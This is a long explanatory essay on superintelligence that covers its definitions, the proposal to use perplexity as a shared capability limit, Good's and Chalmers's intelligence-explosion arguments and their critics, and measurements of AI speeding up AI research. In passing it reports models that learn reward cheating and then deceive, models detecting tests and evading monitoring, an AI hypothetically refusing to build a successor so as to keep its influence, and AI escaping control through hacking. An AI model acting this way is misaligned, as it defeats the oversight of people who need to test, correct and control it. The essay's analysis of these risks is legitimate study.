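A chess engine meets none of the three definitions, because it is superhuman at one activity and useless at the rest. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that even the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall. Its strength within chess can also be of the weak kind. In its match against Kasparov, Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A person could do the same calculations on paper but, at one position a minute, would need about 380 years to match one second of the computer's work. Kasparov still lost, which suggests that speed can be as decisive as quality in a timed contest.

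The strongest AI models of late 2026 are harder to classify. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) mentions the AI-written solution to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Generations of mathematicians had tried to prove it, so on this problem AI outdid the profession as a whole. Yet the leading models still struggle with physical objects, facts and long projects.

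AI systems that handle objects poorly and lose their way in long projects do not meet Good's definition of superintelligence. They also fail Bostrom's, because these weaknesses affect a large part of what people do all day. Chilson and Schwitzgebel count handling objects as an intellectual activity, since seeing where things are in a cluttered room and grasping them with five fingers take very complex processing. Even if physical tasks are excluded, a system that loses its way in long projects does not greatly exceed people in virtually all domains, as Bostrom's definition requires.

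Such a model is a good example of strange intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against concluding that a silly mistake proves a system lacks general intelligence, or that brilliance at one type of task implies ability at others. Proving the Riemann hypothesis would be little evidence that a system could run a hospital. Mathematics may also be unusually well suited to AI, because computers can check so many of the answers, whereas a hospital manager's decisions are much harder to check.

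A large team of agents also raises the question of what counts as one machine. The mathematician Giansiracusa (2026) argues in *AI Colonies Are Coming* that the frontier of AI has moved from the individual model to what a colony of models can do together. The sociologist James Evans and several colleagues made a related argument in a 2026 essay in the journal *Science*. As the network scientist Petter Holme summarises it in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, humanity together solves problems that are beyond any individual, so AI agents that interact with one another should be able to do the same.

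Holme admires Evans and his colleagues but finds this argument unconvincing. Groups can be stupid as well as intelligent, and he takes the diminishing returns in academic science as a sign that collective intelligence does not keep growing as groups get larger. Past human cooperation produced the knowledge that developers now feed into AI, but he suggests that collective intelligence and stupidity may now roughly cancel out, so that neither people nor teams of AI agents will get much further. He does not claim to know this, and he distrusts arguments that draw conclusions about AI from human society, including his own.

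People's mistakes are usually more varied than those of copies of one AI model. Suppose 101 agents vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, an effect that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. But if the agents are all copies of one model and make exactly the same mistakes, the majority will do no better than a single agent. Real teams of copies probably fall in between, because developers can give them different information and tasks.

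A team of agents has a much easier job when a program can check its answers. If each of 100 independent attempts at a proof has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99 per cent, and the checker will identify it. So the team might look superintelligent in mathematics but ordinary in politics, where nobody has such a checker. To count as a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, it would have to vastly outperform existing organisations in many very general fields.

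### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they gave human empowerment as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. They did not think alignment would be enough, and warned that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

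The limits could rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one broke it.

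Such a limit also requires a scale, which Kelly, Chilson and Schwitzgebel say is missing. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ".

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If the model gives the actual next token a probability of one half, its loss on that token is −ln(1/2), or about 0.69. If the probability is one tenth, the loss is about 2.3. Researchers average the loss over text the model wasn't trained on. This average is the log-perplexity, and raising e to that power gives the perplexity. An average loss of 0.69 means a perplexity of about 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

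OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that modern AI methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a vast amount of data. This is plausible, because a model that predicts the next line of a proof well has to pick up something about how proofs work. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not go past it until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

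Perplexity is still a useful measure of progress, while many tests of AI have become too easy, and it suggests that progress has sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it tested on only a small amount of text.

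The slow improvement in perplexity before 2026 is a bigger problem for the proposal. GPT-5.2 appeared almost three years after GPT-4, yet Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that their scores differed little. AI improved greatly during that time, mostly because of what developers did after the first stage of training, which is the only stage perplexity measures. The most important of these later methods was reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results.

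Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this point in his reply on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's own loss figures and praises the measure as a research tool, since it can help forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage, but finds it much less suitable as the basis for a limit. The Chinese blogger 极客慢生活 (2026) gives the figures in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had almost identical losses of 0.902 to 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a better loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit set at 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

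Kaplan also thinks that companies could game the measure, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that such training has its own alignment problems. A model that learns to collect rewards by cheating on programming tasks may also deceive people in other situations, as Anthropic found in 2025. A badly chosen limit could therefore make AI more dangerous at the same level of perplexity.

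A cap on perplexity would probably still slow progress to some extent. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier. If the leading companies' private models behaved the same way, which Ivanov calls far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

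Comparing models from different companies is also difficult. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models each give a sentence a total probability of one in a thousand. If one divides the sentence into three tokens and the other into five, their average losses per token are 2.3 and 1.4, although they predicted the sentence equally well. Researchers could correct for this by measuring loss per character, but they would also need a shared test text, because OpenAI took its test text from its private codebase.

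None of these corrections would show how far AI exceeds people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models were better than humans at predicting the next token. By this measure, machines overtook us years ago, when they were plainly less capable than people at most things. Perplexity can help a company compare this year's model with last year's, but a limit "relative to people" needs tests that people can also take, in fields where it would matter if AI outperformed them.

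Kaplan wants any limits to be based on several measures. According to 极客慢生活, these should include a model's overall ability after all its training and its tendency to evade monitoring. Lorica would pay at least as much attention to how much of model development AI does itself.

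## The intelligence explosion

The share of model development that AI does itself matters because of an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good's ultraintelligent machine would surpass everyone at intellectual activities, including designing machines. It could therefore design even better machines, which could design better ones still. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever needed to make.

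Good assumed that people would have to understand the brain or human thought better before they could build an ultraintelligent machine, and he offered a theory of how the brain stores meaning and memories. Developers have since made great progress without that understanding, by training large neural networks on data. He also expected such a machine by 2000. Neither mistake weakens his argument much, because it doesn't depend on a date or a method. But the argument doesn't show that a machine able to design a better one would do so, or that the new machine would be more than slightly better.

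### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument so that both gaps are visible. His version has three premises:

1. AI at least as intelligent as an average human will exist before long.
2. Soon after that, AI more intelligent than any human will exist.
3. Soon after that, superintelligence will exist, at least as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse.

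Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so an explosion that took forty years would fit his argument. He also qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples could include a nuclear war, a worldwide ban on AI research or a simple lack of interest. A law of nature that made superintelligence impossible would not count, because then nobody would have the ability to create it and the third premise would be false.

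Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. First, the brain seems to be a machine, made of parts that obey natural laws, so people should eventually be able to build something that does the same job. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. Some philosophers deny that any computer program could reproduce human thought. Chalmers replies that an artificial mind need not be an ordinary program. If the brain relies on some special physical process, engineers might build a device that uses it too. Even so, he wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

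The second premise depends on how people create human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents have no obvious way to improve it to get more intelligent children. Copying a brain into a computer has the same problem, because a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning is extendible because developers can enlarge the network, add data or improve the algorithm, and they have been doing all three for years.

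An opponent could still argue that these improvements will stop near the human level, perhaps because the training text comes from humans. That worry was more natural when models learned only by imitation. Developers now also reward models for answers that a computer has checked, so a model can learn from a correct proof that no human wrote.

The third premise contains Good's explosion. Suppose people build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves. It is a better designer than they are, so it builds a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 49 generations the latest machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as its first human designers. This works only if a more intelligent machine is also a correspondingly better designer of intelligent machines. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption in the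 argument. It only has to hold for one kind of system that people can build, and only for as many generations as superintelligence requires.

One objection to phrases like "10 per cent more intelligent" is that intelligence has no natural scale. Chalmers accepts that on some scales, such as a logarithmic one, the same explosion could look like slow and steady progress. He also offers a version of the argument that doesn't use the concept of intelligence. Programming ability might be self-reinforcing, since good programmers can write programs that are better at programming. An explosion in programming ability would then raise every other ability that improves with it.

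This version has its own weakness, because some abilities may not improve when others do. A system could become extremely good at programming and remain poor at making peace between countries. Chalmers thinks it is an open question how closely such abilities improve together, though he suspects that enough of them do to make any explosion interesting.

### Three growth laws

A simple equation makes the disagreement about the third premise more precise:

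dI/dt = c × I^p

I is the machine's level of ability, and dI/dt is the speed at which that level rises. The constant c sets the general pace. The exponent p measures how strongly current ability speeds up further improvement. Suppose that I starts at 1 and c is 1 per year.

| p | Level after 0.9 years | Time from 1 to 2 | Time from 2 to 4 | Time to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 2.1 | 10 months | 14 months | 61 years |
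| 1 | About 2.5 | 8 months | 8 months | 7 years |
| 2 | 10 | 6 months | 3 months | Just under 1 year |

When p is below 1, the machine gets better at improving itself, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. When p equals 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. When p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. With p = 2, the level is 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite after one year. Growth would have to stop following this curve before then, as with von Foerster's population curve.

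The three cases are very hard to tell apart early on. After three months the levels are about 1.27, 1.28 and 1.33, and nobody can measure an AI system's ability accurately enough to distinguish them. A laboratory could see nearly the same data at the start of an explosion as at the start of a long, slowing climb.

Chalmers's proportionality thesis corresponds roughly to a p of at least 1. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker and takes equally long to build, intelligence grows exponentially. Faster machines could also shorten the generations. Chalmers imagines a first generation that takes two years to build a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent and thinks twice as fast. If each later step takes half as long as the last, infinitely many generations fit into four years. He accepts that the laws of physics rule this out, but he thinks the process might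 still continue until it got close to physical limits.

The gains could also shrink. If the first machine is 10 per cent better than its makers, the next 5 per cent better than the first, the next 2.5 per cent better and so on, the machines keep improving but never exceed about 1.21 times their makers' level. If each gain is nine-tenths of the one before (10 per cent, 9 per cent, 8.1 per cent), the level approaches about 2.65 times the makers'. Both cases are much worse for Good's argument than p = 0.5, where progress slows but has no ceiling. People call all three cases "diminishing returns", which makes it easy to mistake evidence of a slowdown for evidence of a limit.

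### Harder problems

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, aims most of his criticism at the third premise. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he doubts that growth could stay so fast for so long. Intelligence that doubled every two years would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold, so most people who expect an explosion have something faster in mind. In a model by Bostrom that Thorstad discusses, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence.

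His main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s each billion dollars of research spending (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Similarly, the computer chip industry kept Moore's law going between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of its research fell eighteen-fold, and companies made up the difference with far more money and labour.

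The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that the number of researchers has grown to 23 times its 1930 level while economic growth has not sped up. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* suggests that something other than a shortage of ideas might be holding growth back. This could be right about whole economies, where regulation or poor management may waste good ideas. It is less convincing about chips, because the industry was measuring its own product.

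The better reply to Thorstad accepts that ideas get harder to find. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* argues that people also get better at finding them, and that growth depends on the balance between the two. Growth has sped up over the long run. Bostrom's formula has the same form, with the speed of improvement equal to the effort put into it divided by the difficulty of the next step.

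The formula fits into the growth law. Suppose the difficulty of the next improvement rises with the square root of I, so that a machine four times as capable faces problems twice as hard. If research effort rises in proportion to I, then p is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and progress slows. But effort might rise faster, because a better system does better research, and if it also costs less to run, its owner can afford more copies. If effort rises with the square of I, then p is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and an explosion follows even though every new idea is harder to find than the last. The drug industry never had this advantage, because a new drug does not design the next one, and training a new chemist takes decades.

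Thorstad also argues that each increase in computing power adds less intelligence than the last. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips grew from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

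The transistor comparison is fair, but the straight lines depend partly on the scale. On the Elo scale that chess players use, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 points about a hundred to one. A steady rise in a player's rating therefore multiplies the odds of winning, so the same games can show linear growth in rating and exponential growth in odds.

Thorstad's most persuasive criticism is of Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers argues that the gap in design ability between Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent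 than he was but could not have designed a computer, so intelligence and design ability are not the same thing. The gap between Turing and an average person also may not have been small. Without better evidence, both the proportionality thesis and its denial are guesses.

An older form of the objection appeals to the general history of technology. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig observe in their standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, that improvement in a technology tends to follow an S-curve, accelerating at first and then levelling off. Airliners, for example, became much faster between 1930 and 1960 but have hardly become faster since. An S-curve is still compatible with an explosion if it levels off late enough, say at a thousand times human ability.

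The AI researcher François Chollet doubted that a clever machine could improve itself much. In *The Singularity is not coming*, he argued that science progresses at a steady rate even though the number of scientists grows exponentially, and that a self-improving AI would soon stagnate. In a 2017 essay he added that intelligence is a product of its surroundings. A person's abilities depend on their body, culture, tools and books as well as their brain, so a better brain alone would not achieve much more.

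This is a good objection to the idea that a lone program could rewrite its own code and become a genius overnight. It is weaker against an AI company, because the company's systems already have the scientific literature, thousands of copies to work with and a building full of chips. The company also improves these surroundings as well as the systems themselves. Chollet wrote before language models could do research, and his claim that science moves at a steady rate is hard to reconcile with what happened in mathematics in 2026.

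### Chips, physics and human choice

A machine with plenty of good ideas may still have to wait for the results of its experiments. Thorstad borrows an argument about programs with several parts from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If a tenth of a program's running time cannot be shortened, the program can never run more than ten times faster, however fast the other parts become.

Suppose AI researchers spend half their time thinking and writing code, and the other half waiting for test models to train. A machine that thought and coded instantly would only double the speed of their research. They could wait less, for example by running smaller tests, but the results of small tests do not always hold for large models.

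Chips are the most obvious bottleneck because new factories take years to build. But developers can get more out of the chips they have. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, so the same result takes about a sixth of the computation it took a year earlier. In his December 2026 reply to OpenAI, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. He added that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 calculations, which was less than outsiders had supposed.

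Kaplan's figures make it more plausible that an intelligence explosion could begin in software, before new factories are built. Computing power remains a bottleneck, however, because researchers need chips to find out which algorithms work. Kaplan called it perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Physical limits must eventually end any explosion. Thorstad notes that the transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that chips overheat if engineers push too much energy through them, and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Chalmers agrees that such limits exist but sees no reason to think human intelligence is close to them. The limits affect how far an explosion could go, but they give little reason to think one could not start.

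Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was a defeater, specifically a lack of will. People might decide not to build more intelligent machines, or governments might forbid it. The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed in November would be a defeater of this kind if companies kept to them. A machine might also refuse to build a more capable successor in order to keep its own influence, especially if it couldn't be sure of aligning the successor's goals with its own.

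When Chalmers discussed the intelligence explosion at West Point, the American military academy, he asked whether the United States would try to prevent research that could lead to one. The cadets and staff generally agreed that it would not, because a foreign power might then succeed first. Relying on everyone's restraint is a fragile way to prevent an intelligence explosion, since a single developer who continued the research might be enough to cause one.

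### AI in AI research

Until recently people could only argue about these premises in general terms. *When AI Builds AI*, a Georgetown University workshop report (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), reports that by January 2026 AI systems had become an integral part of research at the leading AI companies. Several companies have now published measurements of AI's effect on research.

Anthropic gave the most detailed figures in June. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not the quality of the work. In a March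 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much, which the company also thinks was somewhat too high.

Even the inflated figure contains some information about bottlenecks. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, considered the possibility that tasks other than coding strictly limit the pace of research. If those tasks used to take half of everyone's time, faster coding could at most double the total amount of code, because engineers would be too busy with the other tasks to use any more. An eightfold rise seems to rule out such a strict limit.

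But now that code takes less effort to produce, engineers may be using it for things they would not have bothered with before. A reader of Kwa's post described testing more product ideas than before and finding good ones about as often. Not all of Kwa's colleagues at METR accept his assumptions.

Anthropic's tests of research skill are more informative than its counts of code. In one test, Claude tries to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 the best Claude model made the program run about three times as fast, and by April 2026 a newer model made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. This kind of task suits AI best because the goal is fixed and a computer can check the result.

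In a more open-ended project, Claude agents had to work out how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

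Of all the parts of research, Claude is still worst at choosing what to work on. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a human researcher had taken an unproductive direction, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. These results suggest that Claude's judgement is improving, but they don't show that it is better than the researchers', because Anthropic chose only moments when the human had gone wrong.

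Anthropic argues that this weakness may not matter much, since most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. But the weakness could still create a bottleneck. If people still had to do 5 per cent of the original work at the old speed, research could go at most 20 times faster, however good the machines became at the rest. That would be an enormous acceleration, but research could not pass that limit until machines learned to do the last 5 per cent.

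METR, an outside organization, tried to measure the overall effect. Its staff spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data, including results from unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed material that could have helped competitors. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

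The estimate is based largely on an index that combines many tests of AI. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less finely tuned to such tests than its competitors' models.

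*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. On a simple reading, if progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot check this because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks.

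In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of this statement was less cautious, putting the central estimate just below 2 with the caveat that the real figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed a threshold meant to give Anthropic early warning of dangerous acceleration. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

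A doubling of speed is strong evidence that AI can accelerate AI research, but much weaker evidence of an explosion. A new tool can speed up work once and then add no further speed, as word processors did for writers. If AI doubled the speed of research and had no further effect, progress would continue steadily at the new speed. An explosion requires progress to keep increasing the speed of research. A single speedup within a year cannot show that this is happening, for the same reason that the three growth laws look alike after three months.

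The evidence from Google DeepMind is less clear. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI was writing most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's index of AI capability had been rising at a steady rate. Google DeepMind attributed an unusually good score for its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment.

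A few weeks later, the head of the laboratory, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression when he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Faisal (2026) points out in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not say the process runs on its own. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but a company can release several versions of a model quickly without its best model improving any faster. The October finding is better evidence because it compares progress with an earlier trend, whereas Kavukcuoglu gave an opinion about causes. Neither supports the idea that every leading company has doubled its speed.

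In November, OpenAI published its own measurements of how its researchers spend their time, how many experiments they run and how well its models score. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes its agents' performance as still uneven.

### Forecasts

Some critics think none of this brings superintelligence any closer. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) wrote that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that, if it is possible at all, it is many technical innovations away. He dismissed recursive self-improvement as a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s and that lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with technical details.

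Newport may be right that language models need new ideas to go much further, and Anthropic lists this among the ways its trends could stall. But Good's argument is not weaker for being old, and the charge that its supporters avoid technical details no longer holds. Anthropic published its measurements three months before Newport's essay, and METR published its own two months after it. A better version of Newport's point would be that these measurements mostly cover tasks with clear answers, and inventing a new kind of AI may not be such a task.

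METR's result made several people expect faster progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and estimated that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates may be wrong or that bottlenecks may appear. All these forecasts depend on a trend based on about a year of data continuing through the part of research that machines do worst.

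The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind in November. He had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason. That progress is encouraging evidence about reasoning, but AI research, unlike mathematics, also requires waiting for training runs that can take weeks.

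In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. He and Patel disagree by about a decade, a small gap compared with the centuries that Chalmers allowed. Earlier forecasts are a reason to treat both with caution. Good's date has passed, and so has 2021, when Yudkowsky once expected the singularity.

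### How far it would have to go

Even if an intelligence explosion happens, it might stop too early to support the rest of the argument. Thorstad notes that supporters of the idea usually imagine a machine between 100 and 1,000 times as intelligent as a person. If each generation improves on the last by 10 per cent, reaching that level takes between 49 and 73 generations. A slowdown barely noticeable over three or four generations could end the process well short of that level, so Thorstad's objections are stronger against a superintelligence far beyond human level than against a machine somewhat better than any human.

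The claim that people could never understand the resulting machines requires the most, because faster thinking and more copies would not be enough to make it true. The machines would have to think in ways no human can follow, just as no mouse can follow a person's thinking. Nobody knows how many rounds of improvement this would take, or whether any number would be enough, because no scale measures intelligence from mice to people and beyond.

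People could lose control of a machine well before it became a hundred times as intelligent as they are. It could be enough for the machine to be moderately better than its operators at strategy and breaking into computers, and able to run in many copies. It could reach that level without an intelligence explosion, because growth at p = 0.5 still reaches any level eventually.

Fast growth is also a problem because people need time to test each model before they rely on it. Suppose testing takes five months, and developers submit a model as soon as it reaches level 2. At p = 0.5, their newest model will be at about level 2.6 when the results come back, and the results will probably still be useful. At p = 2, it will be at level 12, so the results are less likely to be useful.

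## What it would mean that humans cannot understand a superintelligence

Developers test a model to find out what it will do, and read its reasoning or study the activity inside its network to find out how it works. People call all of this "understanding", so the claim that nobody could understand a superintelligence can mean at least four things.

| Claim | A case where it is true | What is still possible in that case |
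|---|---|---|
| People cannot predict its actions. | A ten-line program that plays rock, paper, scissors with random numbers from a noisy circuit | Reading the program, following each step and grasping every concept in it |
| People cannot follow its reasoning in the time they have. | A short program that sorts a billion names by comparing them two at a time | Predicting the result, reading the program and grasping the idea behind it |
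| People cannot read its internal workings. | A bus driver's brain | Predicting the route, following the driver's reasons for a detour and sharing the concepts in them |
| People cannot grasp some of its concepts at all. | A dog (standing in for people) whose owner works for wages | Learning when the owner comes home |

The sorting program makes about 29 billion comparisons, which would take a person more than 900 years at one a second. Yet anyone can predict that the result will be an alphabetical list. In each of the first three cases, only one of the four claims is true, so a claim that is true in one of these cases does not entail any of the others.

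It is hard to give an example of a concept that no human can grasp, because anyone who could describe the concept would already have it. A dog doesn't understand wages, and more time or a slower explanation wouldn't help. It can still predict some of what its owner does, so a missing concept doesn't rule out prediction. People who lack one of a machine's concepts might also still be able to study the machine's internal workings. Researchers could find the part of a network that carries the concept, and learn what the machine does without that part, but still not know what the concept is.

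### Predicting a smarter mind

Vinge once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The magazine editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, quotes Vinge's account and explains the reasoning more clearly than Vinge did in 1993. Anyone who could predict exactly what a smarter mind would do could do the same thing, and would then be just as smart. Deep Blue's programmers therefore could not know its moves in advance, although they knew how it chose them.

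Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds the qualification that the programmers cannot predict the program's moves "without machine aid". They could run a second copy of the program on the same position and see what it does. AI developers can similarly test a model's behaviour in advance, but only in situations they think of setting up, and the model may detect that it is being tested.

The argument also fails in very simple settings. A competent adult knows the best way to play noughts and crosses, so a superintelligence could not surprise that person with a better one. The argument also rules out only complete prediction. Most people could not predict a great physicist's next idea, but they could predict that the physicist would leave a burning building.

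Yudkowsky refines the argument by noting that someone can be confident of an outcome without being able to predict the steps that lead to it. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he imagines a friend driving him to the airport. He cannot predict the turns, but he is confident that they will arrive. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of the city, even though every turn might be different. Similarly, he is too weak a chess player to tell Kasparov from an ordinary grandmaster, so he would predict the same move for both in any given position, but he still expects Kasparov to win. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty. As a program gets stronger, people become more confident about the result even though they are less able to predict its moves.

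A commenter on *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* objected that nobody can predict a single coin toss either, yet about half of a large number of tosses will be heads, and coins are not intelligent. But chance alone produces an even split, while a driver who turned at random would almost never reach the airport. Yudkowsky's confidence depends on believing that the driver wants to get there and is competent, and neither belief has an equivalent for coins.

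Arbital uses an imaginary program called RandomBlue to show why competence matters. Suppose you assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those probabilities. Your expectations about the next move are the same for both programs. But if Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably seen something you missed, and you should expect to lose sooner. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably blundered, and you should expect to win sooner. Today's AI systems produce both brilliant ideas and silly mistakes, so it can be hard to tell which of the two a surprising output is.

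People could safely rely on a superintelligence without following its plan if they knew that it was competent and had good goals, just as a passenger doesn't need to check every turn a driver makes. They might also be able to rule out some actions. Yudkowsky (2015) observes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not reach out and knock the board over.

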